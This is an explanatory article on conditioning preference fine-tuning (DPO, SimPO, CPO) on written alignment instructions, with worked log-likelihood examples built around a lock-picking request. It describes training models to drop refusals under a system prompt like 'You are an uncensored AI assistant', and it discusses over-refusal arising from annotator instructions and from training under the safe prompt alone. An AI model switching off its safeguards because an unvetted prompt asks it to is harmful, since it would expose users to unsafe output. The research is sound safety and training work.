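# Conditioning preference fine-tuning of language models on written alignment instructions

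## What is preference fine-tuning, and what is an alignment instruction?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. The model can already write fluent text and answer questions when this stage begins. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, mark the better response in each pair, and adjust the model to make responses like it more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this stage after instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and alongside a newer stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning mostly changes the model's style and how well it matches human preferences that are hard to quantify.

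Preference fine-tuning usually uses a fixed ranking of the responses to each request. In a newer form, the ranking depends on an alignment instruction, a written description of how the model should behave, usually placed in the system prompt before the conversation. The same model can then refuse a borderline request under one instruction and answer it under another.

### The likelihood of a whole response

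A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities, one for each token, and since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, practitioners take logarithms and add:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

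Here x is the user request, y is the response, and π is the policy, the usual term for the model in training. Suppose someone who has lost a house key asks how to get in, and the response is "Call a locksmith", with each word as one token. (A real tokenizer might split "locksmith", and a real response ends with a special token that also has a probability.) If the three tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the response has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. Its log-likelihood is −2.303 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −3.219.

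Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so long responses have low total log-likelihoods whatever their quality. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-likelihood of −22.3, which corresponds to a probability of about two in ten billion. A single log-likelihood therefore means little on its own, and the differences between log-likelihoods are what is informative.

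An alignment instruction I is extra text placed before the request x, so the response's log-likelihood becomes log π(y | I, x). Chat models divide their input by role (system, user, assistant), and a template joins the pieces into one sequence of tokens. Adding "refuse anything risky" might raise the probability of "Call" as the first word from 0.1 to 0.2. If the other word probabilities stay the same, the probability of the whole response rises from 0.04 to 0.08, and its log-likelihood increases by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

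### From demonstrations to pairs

The simplest way to change these numbers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather requests with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely, token by token, with the same loss used in its original training on raw text. As Lambert explains, the loss normally skips the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict questions. Later stages mask the prompt in the same way, so the model conditions on an alignment instruction in the prompt without learning to write it.

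SFT gives the model only examples to imitate. A preference pair adds an example to avoid, since it contains both a preferred response y+ and a rejected response y− to the same request x. Pairs can also take less work to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert response. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates both responses and a human annotator picks the one they prefer.

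To turn such choices into something trainable, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a numerical score, the reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to the other depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y+ beats y− | x) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Nobody observes r directly, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers train a second network to estimate it. They minimise −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) over the collected pairs, then tune the policy to produce responses with high estimated reward.

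Unchecked, that last step tends to go wrong, because the reward estimates are only trustworthy for text resembling the text behind them. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model πref, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities over the policy's own responses:

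KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / πref(y | x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If only two responses were possible, and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5, a policy giving them 0.9 and 0.1 would have a divergence of 0.37. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where the developers choose β. Rafailov and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, because an unconstrained policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pursues the same objective by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

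### One request, two instructions

All of this assumes that the responses to a request have one correct ranking. Suppose a user asks a blunter version of the question about the lost key, "How do I pick the lock on my front door?" One candidate response declines and suggests a locksmith, and the other explains the tools and steps. The operator of a homework helper for children would probably prefer the first, and a locksmithing school would prefer the second.

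*A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA* (Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues, 2026) expresses this sort of difference as written instructions. One of its tests contrasts "Refuse any potentially harmful request" with "Only refuse clearly dangerous requests". In the lock-picking comparison, the refusal should be preferred under the first instruction and the explanation under the second.

Ordinary preference data has no place to record which standard an annotator applied. If seven annotators in ten apply the strict standard, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores the refusal higher by log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. This mild preference for refusal matches neither standard. If the annotators split evenly, the best fit is a difference of zero, and the average loss never falls below log 2, about 0.69, which is the loss from giving each response a probability of one half. More data doesn't help, because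 the reward function has no input that distinguishes the two standards. Wanaskar and colleagues make the same point about the policy, which cannot satisfy two opposite rankings of the same responses if it ignores the instruction.

Annotators have always worked under some instruction. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a change in these instructions. In earlier work, the company had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two responses, and the researchers suspect that this produced a lot of data favouring evasive answers. For the comparison tests in the 2022 paper, they told workers that if two responses were similarly harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. The same pair of responses could get a different winner under the new instruction, but a model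 trained on either set of labels would receive only the outcome, not the instruction behind it.

The remedy is to store the instruction with the pair. A training example grows from three parts, (x, y+, y−), to four, (I, x, y+, y−), and the ranking holds relative to I. For the lock, two such examples would be:

| Alignment instruction (I) | User request (x) | Preferred response (y+) | Rejected response (y−) |
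|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any potentially harmful request. | How do I pick the lock on my front door? | Declines and suggests a locksmith | Explains the tools and steps |
| Only refuse clearly dangerous requests. | How do I pick the lock on my front door? | Explains the tools and steps | Declines and suggests a locksmith |

The Bradley–Terry formula can include the instruction I as an extra input to the reward, which becomes r(I, x, y). The difference in reward between two responses can then be positive under one instruction and negative under the other. Formally, I and x together are just a longer prompt, which the original mathematics of DPO already allows, so adding the instruction changes only what the model learns from the data.

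Real cases are less tidy than the lock. Wanaskar and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who wants to physically intimidate a troublesome neighbour. Their strict instruction warns that the request may involve violence and calls for refusal if there is any risk; the permissive one asks the model to consider whether the user has legitimate educational or informational needs. Under the strict instruction their trained model refuses outright. Under the permissive one it recommends a calm conversation, a mediator or legal advice, and warns of serious consequences from intimidation. So neither answer helps with the intimidation, and what the permissive instruction buys here is a useful redirection in place of a bare refusal. (This is one example that they picked for display, so it demonstrates the intended behaviour and says little about how reliably the model achieves it.)

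### How to behave and what to do

An alignment instruction specifies how the model should behave, while a task instruction specifies what it should do, such as translate a letter, find a bug or explain how locks work. Wanaskar and colleagues make roughly this distinction. They treat the model's stance on uncertainty, its threshold for refusing and its wordiness as matters of alignment, and the user's purpose as part of the task.

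Where a text appears in the conversation is only a rough guide to what kind of text it is. System prompts also contain facts such as the date and time, and users often mix the two sorts of instruction in a single sentence. In Lambert's example, a user asks the model for an email summarizing the past month's work, which is the task, and tells it to write in the role of a burnt-out employee, which is a manner of doing the task.

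A more dependable test is to keep the request fixed and change the other text. If the task stays the same and only the standard for a good response changes, the text is an alignment instruction. For example, "refuse anything risky" is an alignment instruction, because replacing it with "refuse only what is clearly dangerous" changes the standard but not the task. "Translate this" is not one, because replacing it with "summarise this" changes the task.

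"Be concise" is hard to classify. It passes the test, because the question is the same and a good answer is merely shorter. Yet a user who asks for a one-sentence summary has arguably made length part of the task. Wanaskar and colleagues list "concise" among their ten types of alignment instruction, beside types such as "conservative", "regulatory" and "empathetic", and they run a separate experiment that compares a limit of 50 words with a minimum of 200. Elsewhere in the same paper they assign tone and format to ordinary instruction-following, which they regard as surface compliance and contrast with a robust change of policy. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a 50-word limit is clearly a format rule. Their ten sample answers to the neighbour request raise the same problem, because all ten decline to help with intimidation and differ mainly in framing, tone and length.

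In practice, most such cases can be decided by scope. A rule that applies to whatever the user may ask next belongs in I, and a request about only the current answer belongs in x. This is a convention, and some texts will not fit it neatly. For training, it matters more whether the text changes which response should be preferred.

### From a constitution to the system prompt

Steering a model by written principles became prominent with Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they replaced those labels with short lists of principles. In the first stage, a model answers provocative requests, criticises its own answers using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites them. This stage ends with supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the resulting model produces two responses to each request. A separate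 model receives both responses, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and a multiple-choice question about which response is better. Its probabilities for the two options become the label. The team mixed 182,831 comparisons generated this way with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then tuned the assistant by reinforcement learning.

The principle is therefore in the labelling model's prompt but not in the assistant's. After training, the assistant has one disposition, some blend of all sixteen principles, and nothing in its input selects among them. To change that disposition, the developers must rewrite the principles, relabel the pairs and train again. This is still much faster than gathering new human labels, which was one of the motives for the method. When the researchers reworded the principles to discourage accusatory responses, the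 model's behaviour did seem to improve, judging from their reading of its output. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues say that such principles should be adapted to a model's intended use and location. Their procedure would require training another model for each adaptation.

Companies have since written longer documents of this kind, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. Longer documents can still leave it unclear which response should rank higher. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared the behaviour of twelve leading models in scenarios where principles conflict, and found contradictions and ambiguous passages in existing specifications. A one-line alignment instruction leaves at least as much room for interpretation, so whoever labels the pairs must still decide what it implies for a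 particular request.

Principles became changeable when researchers put them in the policy's own input during preference training. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) did this with system prompts for safety settings. Wanaskar and colleagues extend the approach to a wider range of instructions and describe the alternative as a policy frozen into the weights, with little beyond "prompt hacks" to adjust it. That description undersells ordinary prompting, which requires no further training and which Lambert calls the default way for users to change a model's behaviour. Instruction-conditioned preference training trains the model directly to adjust its behaviour to instructions, using pairs of responses in which the instruction determines the ranking.

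## How is the gap between preferred and rejected responses defined?

When the instruction determines which response is preferred, training needs a measure that increases as the policy learns that ranking. The raw gap is the policy's log-likelihood of the preferred response minus its log-likelihood of the rejected one. DPO uses the reference-corrected gap, which is the raw gap minus the same difference under the frozen reference model. The correction comes from the RLHF objective, and the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues still holds when every line is conditioned on the instruction.

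### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

With the instruction in the prompt, the RLHF objective becomes:

maximise E[r(I, x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | I, x) ‖ πref(· | I, x))

Here E is an average over the instructions and requests in the training data and over the responses that the policy generates. The KL divergence is itself an average over those responses, so both terms fit under one E. Dividing by −β then turns the problem into a minimisation:

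minimise E[log(π(y | I, x) / πref(y | I, x)) − r(I, x, y) / β]

To solve it, define a new distribution π*. Multiply the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r / β), so that responses with high rewards gain weight, and divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(y | I, x) = πref(y | I, x) · exp(r(I, x, y) / β) / Z(I, x)

Z(I, x) = Σ πref(y | I, x) · exp(r(I, x, y) / β), summed over all responses y

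The total Z is called the normaliser. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(I, x), averaged over prompts. Z does not depend on the policy π, so minimising this quantity means minimising the divergence, which is smallest when π = π*.

Suppose the lock-picking request has only two possible responses, and under the strict instruction the reference model refuses with probability 0.2 and explains with probability 0.8. The refusal has a reward of 1, the explanation has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The weights are then 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Z is 1.344 and the optimal policy refuses with probability 0.40. A policy that always refused would get a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 1.61, so the optimal policy still explains more often than it refuses, even though the reward favours refusal.

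A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z this way. DPO gets around the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(I, x, y) = β · log(π*(y | I, x) / πref(y | I, x)) + β · log Z(I, x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair have the same β · log Z(I, x), which cancels:

r(I, x, y+) − r(I, x, y−) = β · [log(π*(y+ | I, x) / πref(y+ | I, x)) − log(π*(y− | I, x) / πref(y− | I, x))]

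The last step replaces the unknown π* with πθ, the policy in training, and minimises the negative log-probability of the observed preferences. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, groups the terms by model, which makes the loss easier to read:

Δθ = log πθ(y+ | I, x) − log πθ(y− | I, x)

Δref = log πref(y+ | I, x) − log πref(y− | I, x)

Δ = Δθ − Δref, and the loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ)

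Δθ is the raw gap, Δ is the reference-corrected gap, and βΔ is the reward margin in training logs. Kruzhilov's notation does not include the instruction. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality if the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability. For any reward function, there is then a policy whose log-ratios produce the same preference probabilities as the reward function.

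### Why both responses need the same instruction and request

The normaliser sums over every possible response to one prompt. Changing the instruction or the request changes the reference model's probabilities and the rewards, and therefore the sum. The two normalisers cancel only when both responses have the same instruction I and the same request x.

This rules out a tempting shortcut. A developer who wants switching might take a single response, the refusal, and train the policy to make it more likely under the strict instruction I₁ than under the permissive instruction I₂. The difference between its two rewards is:

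r(I₁, x, y) − r(I₂, x, y) = β · [log(π*(y | I₁, x) / πref(y | I₁, x)) − log(π*(y | I₂, x) / πref(y | I₂, x))] + β · [log Z(I₁, x) − log Z(I₂, x)]

The final bracket need not be zero, and preference data can't determine its value. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. For example, adding 100 to every reward under the strict instruction, but not under the permissive one, would not change any ranking in the data. This framework therefore gives no definite answer to whether a refusal is better under one instruction than under the other.

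The data instead need two examples, each comparing two responses under one instruction. The algebra doesn't depend on where the responses came from, so a refusal that a model wrote under the strict instruction can be the rejected response under the permissive one, as long as the permissive instruction is in the prompt when the policy and the reference model score it. A bug that attached the instruction to only one response of a pair would be easy to miss, because the program would still return a plausible loss.

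### The raw and corrected gaps on one request

The following invented log-likelihoods show how the gaps can conflict. The request is again how to pick the lock on one's own front door, and β is 0.1.

| | Strict instruction, refusal preferred | Permissive instruction, explanation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model: preferred, rejected | −40, −46 | −45, −42 |
| Policy: preferred, rejected | −38, −50 | −43, −42 |
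| Raw gap Δθ | 12 | −1 |
| Reference gap Δref | 6 | −3 |
| Corrected gap Δ | 6 | 2 |
| σ(β × raw gap) | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| σ(β × corrected gap) | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Under the strict instruction, both gaps are positive. The reference model already put the refusal ahead by 6, and training added another 6, so the raw gap is 12. A loss on the raw gap would treat the pair as mostly learnt, with a probability of 0.77 for the correct ranking. DPO counts only the 6 added by training, which gives a probability of 0.65.

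Under the permissive instruction, the two gaps have opposite signs. The reference model made the refusal e³, or about 20, times as likely as the explanation, and training has cut that ratio to e¹, or about 2.7. DPO's loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, and the pair would be logged as correct if the only criterion were a positive reward margin. Yet the policy still gives the refusal more probability than the explanation, even though the explanation is the preferred response under this instruction.

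A raw gap of −1 does not necessarily mean that the model still refuses, because the gap compares only two exact texts. There are many ways to refuse and many more ways to explain a lock, so a model could give this refusal a higher probability than this explanation and still explain in most of its sampled answers. Length also affects the gap, since every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood.

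### SimPO's per-token gap and target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, deal with length directly and drop the reference model. Their score for a response is β times its average log-likelihood per token. They also subtract a target margin γ, a positive number that the difference in scores must exceed before the loss treats the preferred response as more likely than not to win:

loss = −log σ((β / |y+|) · log πθ(y+ | I, x) − (β / |y−|) · log πθ(y− | I, x) − γ)

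Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and SimPO's formula also has no I. Suppose the refusal in the example has 20 tokens and the explanation has 40. Under the strict instruction, the policy's averages are −38 / 20 = −1.90 for the refusal and −50 / 40 = −1.25 for the explanation, so the per-token gap is −0.65. Under the permissive instruction, the explanation averages −1.075 and the refusal −2.10, so the gap is +1.025. These signs are the reverse of those for the raw gap, which was positive for the strict pair and negative for the permissive pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's probability for the correct ranking is 0.09 on the strict pair and 0.74 on the permissive one. Most of SimPO's training signal would therefore come from the strict pair, which has the larger gap under DPO.

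Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of β are much larger than DPO's 0.1, but they multiply an average over the response's tokens rather than a sum. For a 30-token response, a β of 2 on the average equals a β of about 0.07 on the sum.

The case for the average rests partly on how models generate text. Meng and colleagues argue that training should optimise roughly the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be the policy's average log-likelihood, without a reference model. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones, commonly ranks candidates by this average. The argument is weaker for ordinary sampling, where the probability of producing an exact text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

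The SimPO paper tested a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-likelihood. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes agreement between the two rankings as "often violated in DPO". But SimPO's measure both removes the reference correction and divides by length, so we can't tell from the almost-half figure how often the raw log-likelihood gap is negative.

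Experiments that removed parts of SimPO give clearer evidence on length. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, SimPO reached a win rate of 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO. SimPO fell to 16.8% without the target margin and to 11.9% without the division by length, which also made its output long and repetitive. Total log-likelihood tends to be lower for longer responses, so training on it pushed the model to inflate the probability of long text when the preferred response was long. DPO partly avoids this problem because a long response has a low log-likelihood under both models, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the length effect. Across held-out responses,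 the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and length was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

Length is especially important in instruction-conditioned data because the preferred response will often be a short refusal under a strict instruction and a longer explanation under a permissive one. An error in handling length can therefore look like a difference in how well the model obeys the two instructions. Meng and colleagues didn't test this case, as their pairs had no alignment instructions.

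In Meng and colleagues' comparison, SimPO also took about 20% less time than an ordinary DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per processor, though DPO can match the memory figure by running the frozen reference model separately. However, SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with careful tuning, but they acknowledge that in principle the model could reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

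### When DPO matches RLHF

The permissive pair, with its corrected gap of +2 and raw gap of −1, is the kind of case at the centre of a dispute over what DPO guarantees. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy itself gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. The formula for π* shows when this happens. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the raw gap of the optimal policy, written Δ* here:

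Δ* = Δref + (r(I, x, y+) − r(I, x, y−)) / β

So Δ* is positive only if Δref is greater than minus the reward difference divided by β. In the example with two responses, the reference gap was log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 and the reward added 1, so Δ* was −0.39 and the optimal policy failed the condition.

For the permissive lock pair, the reference gap is −3 and β is 0.1, so the reward difference has to exceed 0.3 for the optimal raw gap to be positive. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who apply the permissive instruction must then choose the explanation more than 57% of the time. If they choose it 55% of the time, the reward difference is 0.2 and the optimal raw gap is −1, which is the policy's current gap. If they choose it 73% of the time, the reward difference is 1 and the optimal raw gap is +7. A single recorded preference could come from either case, and the loss on it is the same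 in both.

Yang and colleagues say that when the condition fails, DPO optimizes for an advantage over the reference model, while RLHF optimizes for something else. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose raw gap is negative but higher than the reference model's. The lock policy is in this space because its raw gap is −1 and the reference model's is −3. They say a policy may get stuck there during training, because DPO adjusts the policy less on a pair as that pair's corrected gap grows.

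However, the theorem is stronger than its proof supports. To show that the methods diverge when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF-optimal policy and slightly widen the gap on one pair, which lowers the DPO loss. This works for any pair in which the same response is always labeled as preferred, whether or not the condition holds. DPO can keep lowering the loss on such a pair by widening the gap indefinitely. A sufficiently flexible reward model fitted to the same labels would have no finite best reward difference either.

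If labels instead vary according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the explanation winning 55% of comparisons and the refusal 45%, the average loss is lowest where σ(0.1 × Δ) = 0.55, at a corrected gap of about 2. The raw gap is then −1, the same as under RLHF, even though the condition fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the optimal policy's raw gap, and one of their later proofs gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF without imposing the condition. Their result is better understood as a warning that the objective DPO and RLHF share can itself favour the rejected response.

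That warning matters for alignment instructions because a reference model that strongly tends to refuse will often have a negative gap when a permissive instruction calls for an explanation. A falling loss then doesn't establish that the model has switched to favoring the explanation. The policy is more likely to get stuck when the reference gap is more negative, because DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.50 and falls as Δ grows. For the lock pair, the weight would still be 0.43 when the raw gap reached zero, so it would hardly hinder the switch. With a reference gap of −47, the weight would have dropped to 0.009 by that point.

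Gaps of that size do occur. Yang and colleagues measured reference gaps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found a standard deviation of 46.7. The condition failed for 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1. They take this as evidence of a misaligned reference model, but much of the spread probably comes from length. Adding 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, lowers a response's log-likelihood by 44.6. Their reward scale is also odd, because the average reward term of 0.20 implies an average reward difference of only 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, that would mean annotators chose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. A larger reward scale would lower the failure rate, but with gaps this wide the rate would still be well above zero.

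### The proposed constraint

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a bonus for a large raw gap to the RLHF objective. The loss then subtracts a margin from βΔ, so the policy must do more than improve slightly on the reference model. The margin is γ times the sum of 1 / πref(y+) and 1 / πref(y−), where γ is now the weight of the bonus. Taken literally, this formula can't work for whole responses. The permissive pair has reference log-likelihoods of −45 and −42, so with their chosen γ of 0.25 the margin would be about 9 × 10¹⁸, far larger than any gap the policy could achieve. A working implementation presumably rescales these probabilities, perhaps by length, but the published algorithm doesn't include that step.

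A stricter version, E-CPOC, requires the raw gap to reach a set minimum m. Ignoring some smoothing, its loss is −log σ(β(Δ − max(0, m − Δref))). With m = 1, the permissive lock pair needs a correction of 4, and the loss becomes −log σ(β(Δθ − 1)). The reference gap cancels, so the loss depends only on the policy's own gap, not on how much it improves on the reference model's. The strict pair has a reference gap of 6, which is already above the minimum, so it keeps the ordinary DPO loss.

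The experiments, however, tested CPO, not E-CPOC. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. (SimPO's lead over DPO is much smaller here than in the tests by Meng and colleagues.) CPO's advantage grew when Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. DPO then reached 17.2% and CPO 27.6%, but a newer judge scored these runs, so they aren't comparable with the first set.

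Yang and colleagues also ran DPO with negative reference gaps replaced by zero, which is equivalent to E-CPOC with a minimum of zero and no smoothing. It scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Removing negative reference gaps alone therefore can't account for CPO's performance, and E-CPOC still needs to be tested with a positive minimum.

### Should the reference model see the instruction?

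All the formulas so far include the instruction I in the reference model's prompt. This is the natural reading of DPO, in which both models receive the same input, but the algebra also works if the reference distribution is πref(y | x), without the instruction. The normaliser still depends only on I and x, so it still cancels. The consequences of this choice can be analysed, but no experiments support the analysis.

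Suppose that without any instruction the reference model gives the refusal a log-likelihood of −41 and the explanation −45. The two lock pairs then look like this:

| | Strict | Permissive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's raw gap | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Reference gap, instruction shown | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Corrected gap, instruction shown | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Reference gap, instruction hidden | 4 | −4 | 0 |
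| Corrected gap, instruction hidden | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The sums measure how much a model's preference shifts when the instruction changes, because the same two responses appear in both columns with the preference reversed. The policy's preference shifts by 11 in total. The untrained model already shifts by 3 when prompted, so training has added 8. If the reference model sees the instruction, the corrected gaps sum to 8. If the instruction is hidden from it, its own two gaps cancel and the corrected gaps sum to 11, so the effect of prompting is counted as progress.

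The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so if both are given the instruction, every corrected gap is zero before training and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If only the policy is given the instruction, the strict pair starts with a corrected gap of 2 and a loss of 0.60, and the training log would show a positive reward margin before the model had learnt anything.

The choice also changes the result of training. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 for the strict pair adds 2 to the reference gap. If the reference model is given the instruction, the optimal raw gap is 6 + 2 = 8, an improvement on prompting alone. If it isn't, the optimum is 4 + 2 = 6, which the untrained model already achieves with the instruction in its prompt. In this second case, a smaller reward difference would make training weaken the model's response to the instruction. This is because the KL penalty measures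 distance from a model that wasn't given the instruction, so it penalizes following the instruction at all.

Hiding the instruction from the reference model saves computation. The reference model is frozen, so developers can compute its log-likelihoods once and store them, and a pair of responses used under ten instructions would need one set of values instead of ten. But showing the instruction is the better default when the aim is to improve on prompting. Reward margins from the two arrangements aren't comparable. In both, the fair baseline for a trained model is the untrained model with the same instruction in its prompt.

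## How are training pairs built so that the instruction decides which response wins?

Putting an alignment instruction in the prompt doesn't force the policy to use it. If the preferred response is always the more polite one, for example, the policy can learn to favour politeness and ignore the instruction. The usual remedy is to train on flipped pairs, in which the same two responses swap ranks when the instruction changes, as in the two lock-picking examples.

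### One pair of responses, two opposite system prompts

Configurable safety tuning (CST), which Gallego introduced in 2024, is an early version of this method. A language model answers a request without restrictions, then criticises its answer and rewrites it as a safe one. Ordinary DPO would train on this pair once, with the safe revision preferred, but CST uses it twice. The safe revision wins under a system prompt that asks for a harmless assistant, and the original wins under the prompt "You are an uncensored AI assistant". The DPO loss stays the same, and the extra example needs no new responses.

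Gallego compared CST with DPO trained on the same responses under the safe prompt only. The two base models were OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B, both open models. Each version answered adversarial requests under both prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers matched the prompt. The scores are the share of answers that matched:

| Model | Safe prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|
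| OpenHermes, untrained | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes, DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes, CST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR, untrained | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SOLAR, DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR, CST | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The DPO runs contained no examples with the uncensored prompt, yet they almost eliminated uncensored answers because the effect of training on one prompt spread to the other. With CST, the models kept responding differently to the two prompts, and their average scores on four general benchmarks didn't fall.

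Gallego doesn't report the size of the test, but it was probably small. Every score in the table matches a whole number out of 26, so there may have been only 26 requests. In a second experiment, which added data on honest and role-playing assistants, untrained SOLAR scored 0.38 under the uncensored prompt, compared with 0.65 in the first. Variation of that size can't explain a drop from 0.85 to 0.12, but it makes the difference between 0.96 and 1.00 meaningless. The test also used only the two system prompts from training, so it shows that the models learnt those two settings but is weak evidence of how they would respond to other wordings.

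### Why the ranking has to flip

The DPO loss itself accounts for much of this pattern. The results in this subsection are derivations from the loss, not experimental findings.

Take the lock-picking request again. Let h₁ be the reference-corrected gap between the refusal and the explanation under the strict instruction, and let h₂ be the same gap, still refusal minus explanation, under the permissive one. The refusal should win under the strict instruction and lose under the permissive one, so the two losses are:

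strict loss = −log σ(βh₁)

permissive loss = −log σ(−βh₂)

If the policy and the reference model both ignore the instruction, h₁ and h₂ are the same number h, and the mean of the two losses is:

mean loss = ½ · log(2 + e^(βh) + e^(−βh))

The two exponentials add up to at least 2, so the mean loss can't fall below ½ · log 4 = log 2, or 0.693, the same minimum as for evenly split annotators. Favouring the refusal lowers the strict loss but raises the permissive loss by more. At βh = 2, the strict loss is 0.13 and the permissive loss is 2.13, with a mean of 1.13.

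If the refusal wins under both instructions, both losses are −log σ(βh), which is 0.13 at βh = 2 and 0.007 at βh = 5. A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore drive the loss towards zero.

The floor of 0.693 also applies when the instruction shifts both models' rankings by the same amount, since h₁ and h₂ are then equal. Let S = h₁ − h₂, which is the sum of the two corrected gaps when each is measured as preferred minus rejected. Because −log σ is convex, the mean loss is at least log(1 + e^(−βS/2)). It can fall below 0.693 only if S is positive, meaning that the instruction shifts the policy's ranking more than the reference model's. In the earlier lock example, the corrected gaps were 6 and 2 with the instruction shown to both models, so S = 8. At β = 0.1, the mean loss is 0.518, just above the bound of 0.513.

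The average loss on held-out flipped pairs is a useful check on whether training has improved on prompting. The average over a mixed dataset is less informative, because pairs that never flip can lower it on their own.

A similar cancellation happens in the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's weights. Let g₁ be the gradient of the log-likelihood of the refusal minus that of the explanation under the strict instruction, and let g₂ be the same gradient under the permissive one. Their common part is c = (g₁ + g₂) / 2, and half their difference is d = (g₁ − g₂) / 2. At the start of training every corrected gap is zero, so DPO weights both examples equally, and gradient descent pushes the weights in these directions:

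strict example, refusal preferred: (β/2) · (c + d)

permissive example, explanation preferred: (β/2) · (−c + d)

both together: β · d

The common part cancels, which would have made the refusal more likely under both instructions, and only the part that separates the instructions remains. If the refusal won under both instructions, the total would be β · c, and the initial push would contain only the common part.

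The same algebra suggests why DPO under the safe prompt alone damaged the uncensored setting. Its initial push is (β/2) · (c + d). For a small step, this changes the refusal gap under the uncensored prompt in proportion to |c|² − |d|². Two prompts that differ by a sentence probably produce similar gradients, which would make c larger than d and spread refusals to the uncensored prompt.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if both examples contribute to the same step. Later, DPO gives more weight to whichever example has the smaller corrected gap. In the lock example, the strict pair would have a weight of 0.35 and the permissive pair 0.45, so the permissive pair would counteract a general drift towards refusal.

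Cancelling the common part also removes any initial push towards a response that is better under both instructions, such as one that is better written. Flipped pairs train the model to switch its preference when the instruction changes, so developers need other data to improve general quality.

### When the data lets a model ignore the instruction

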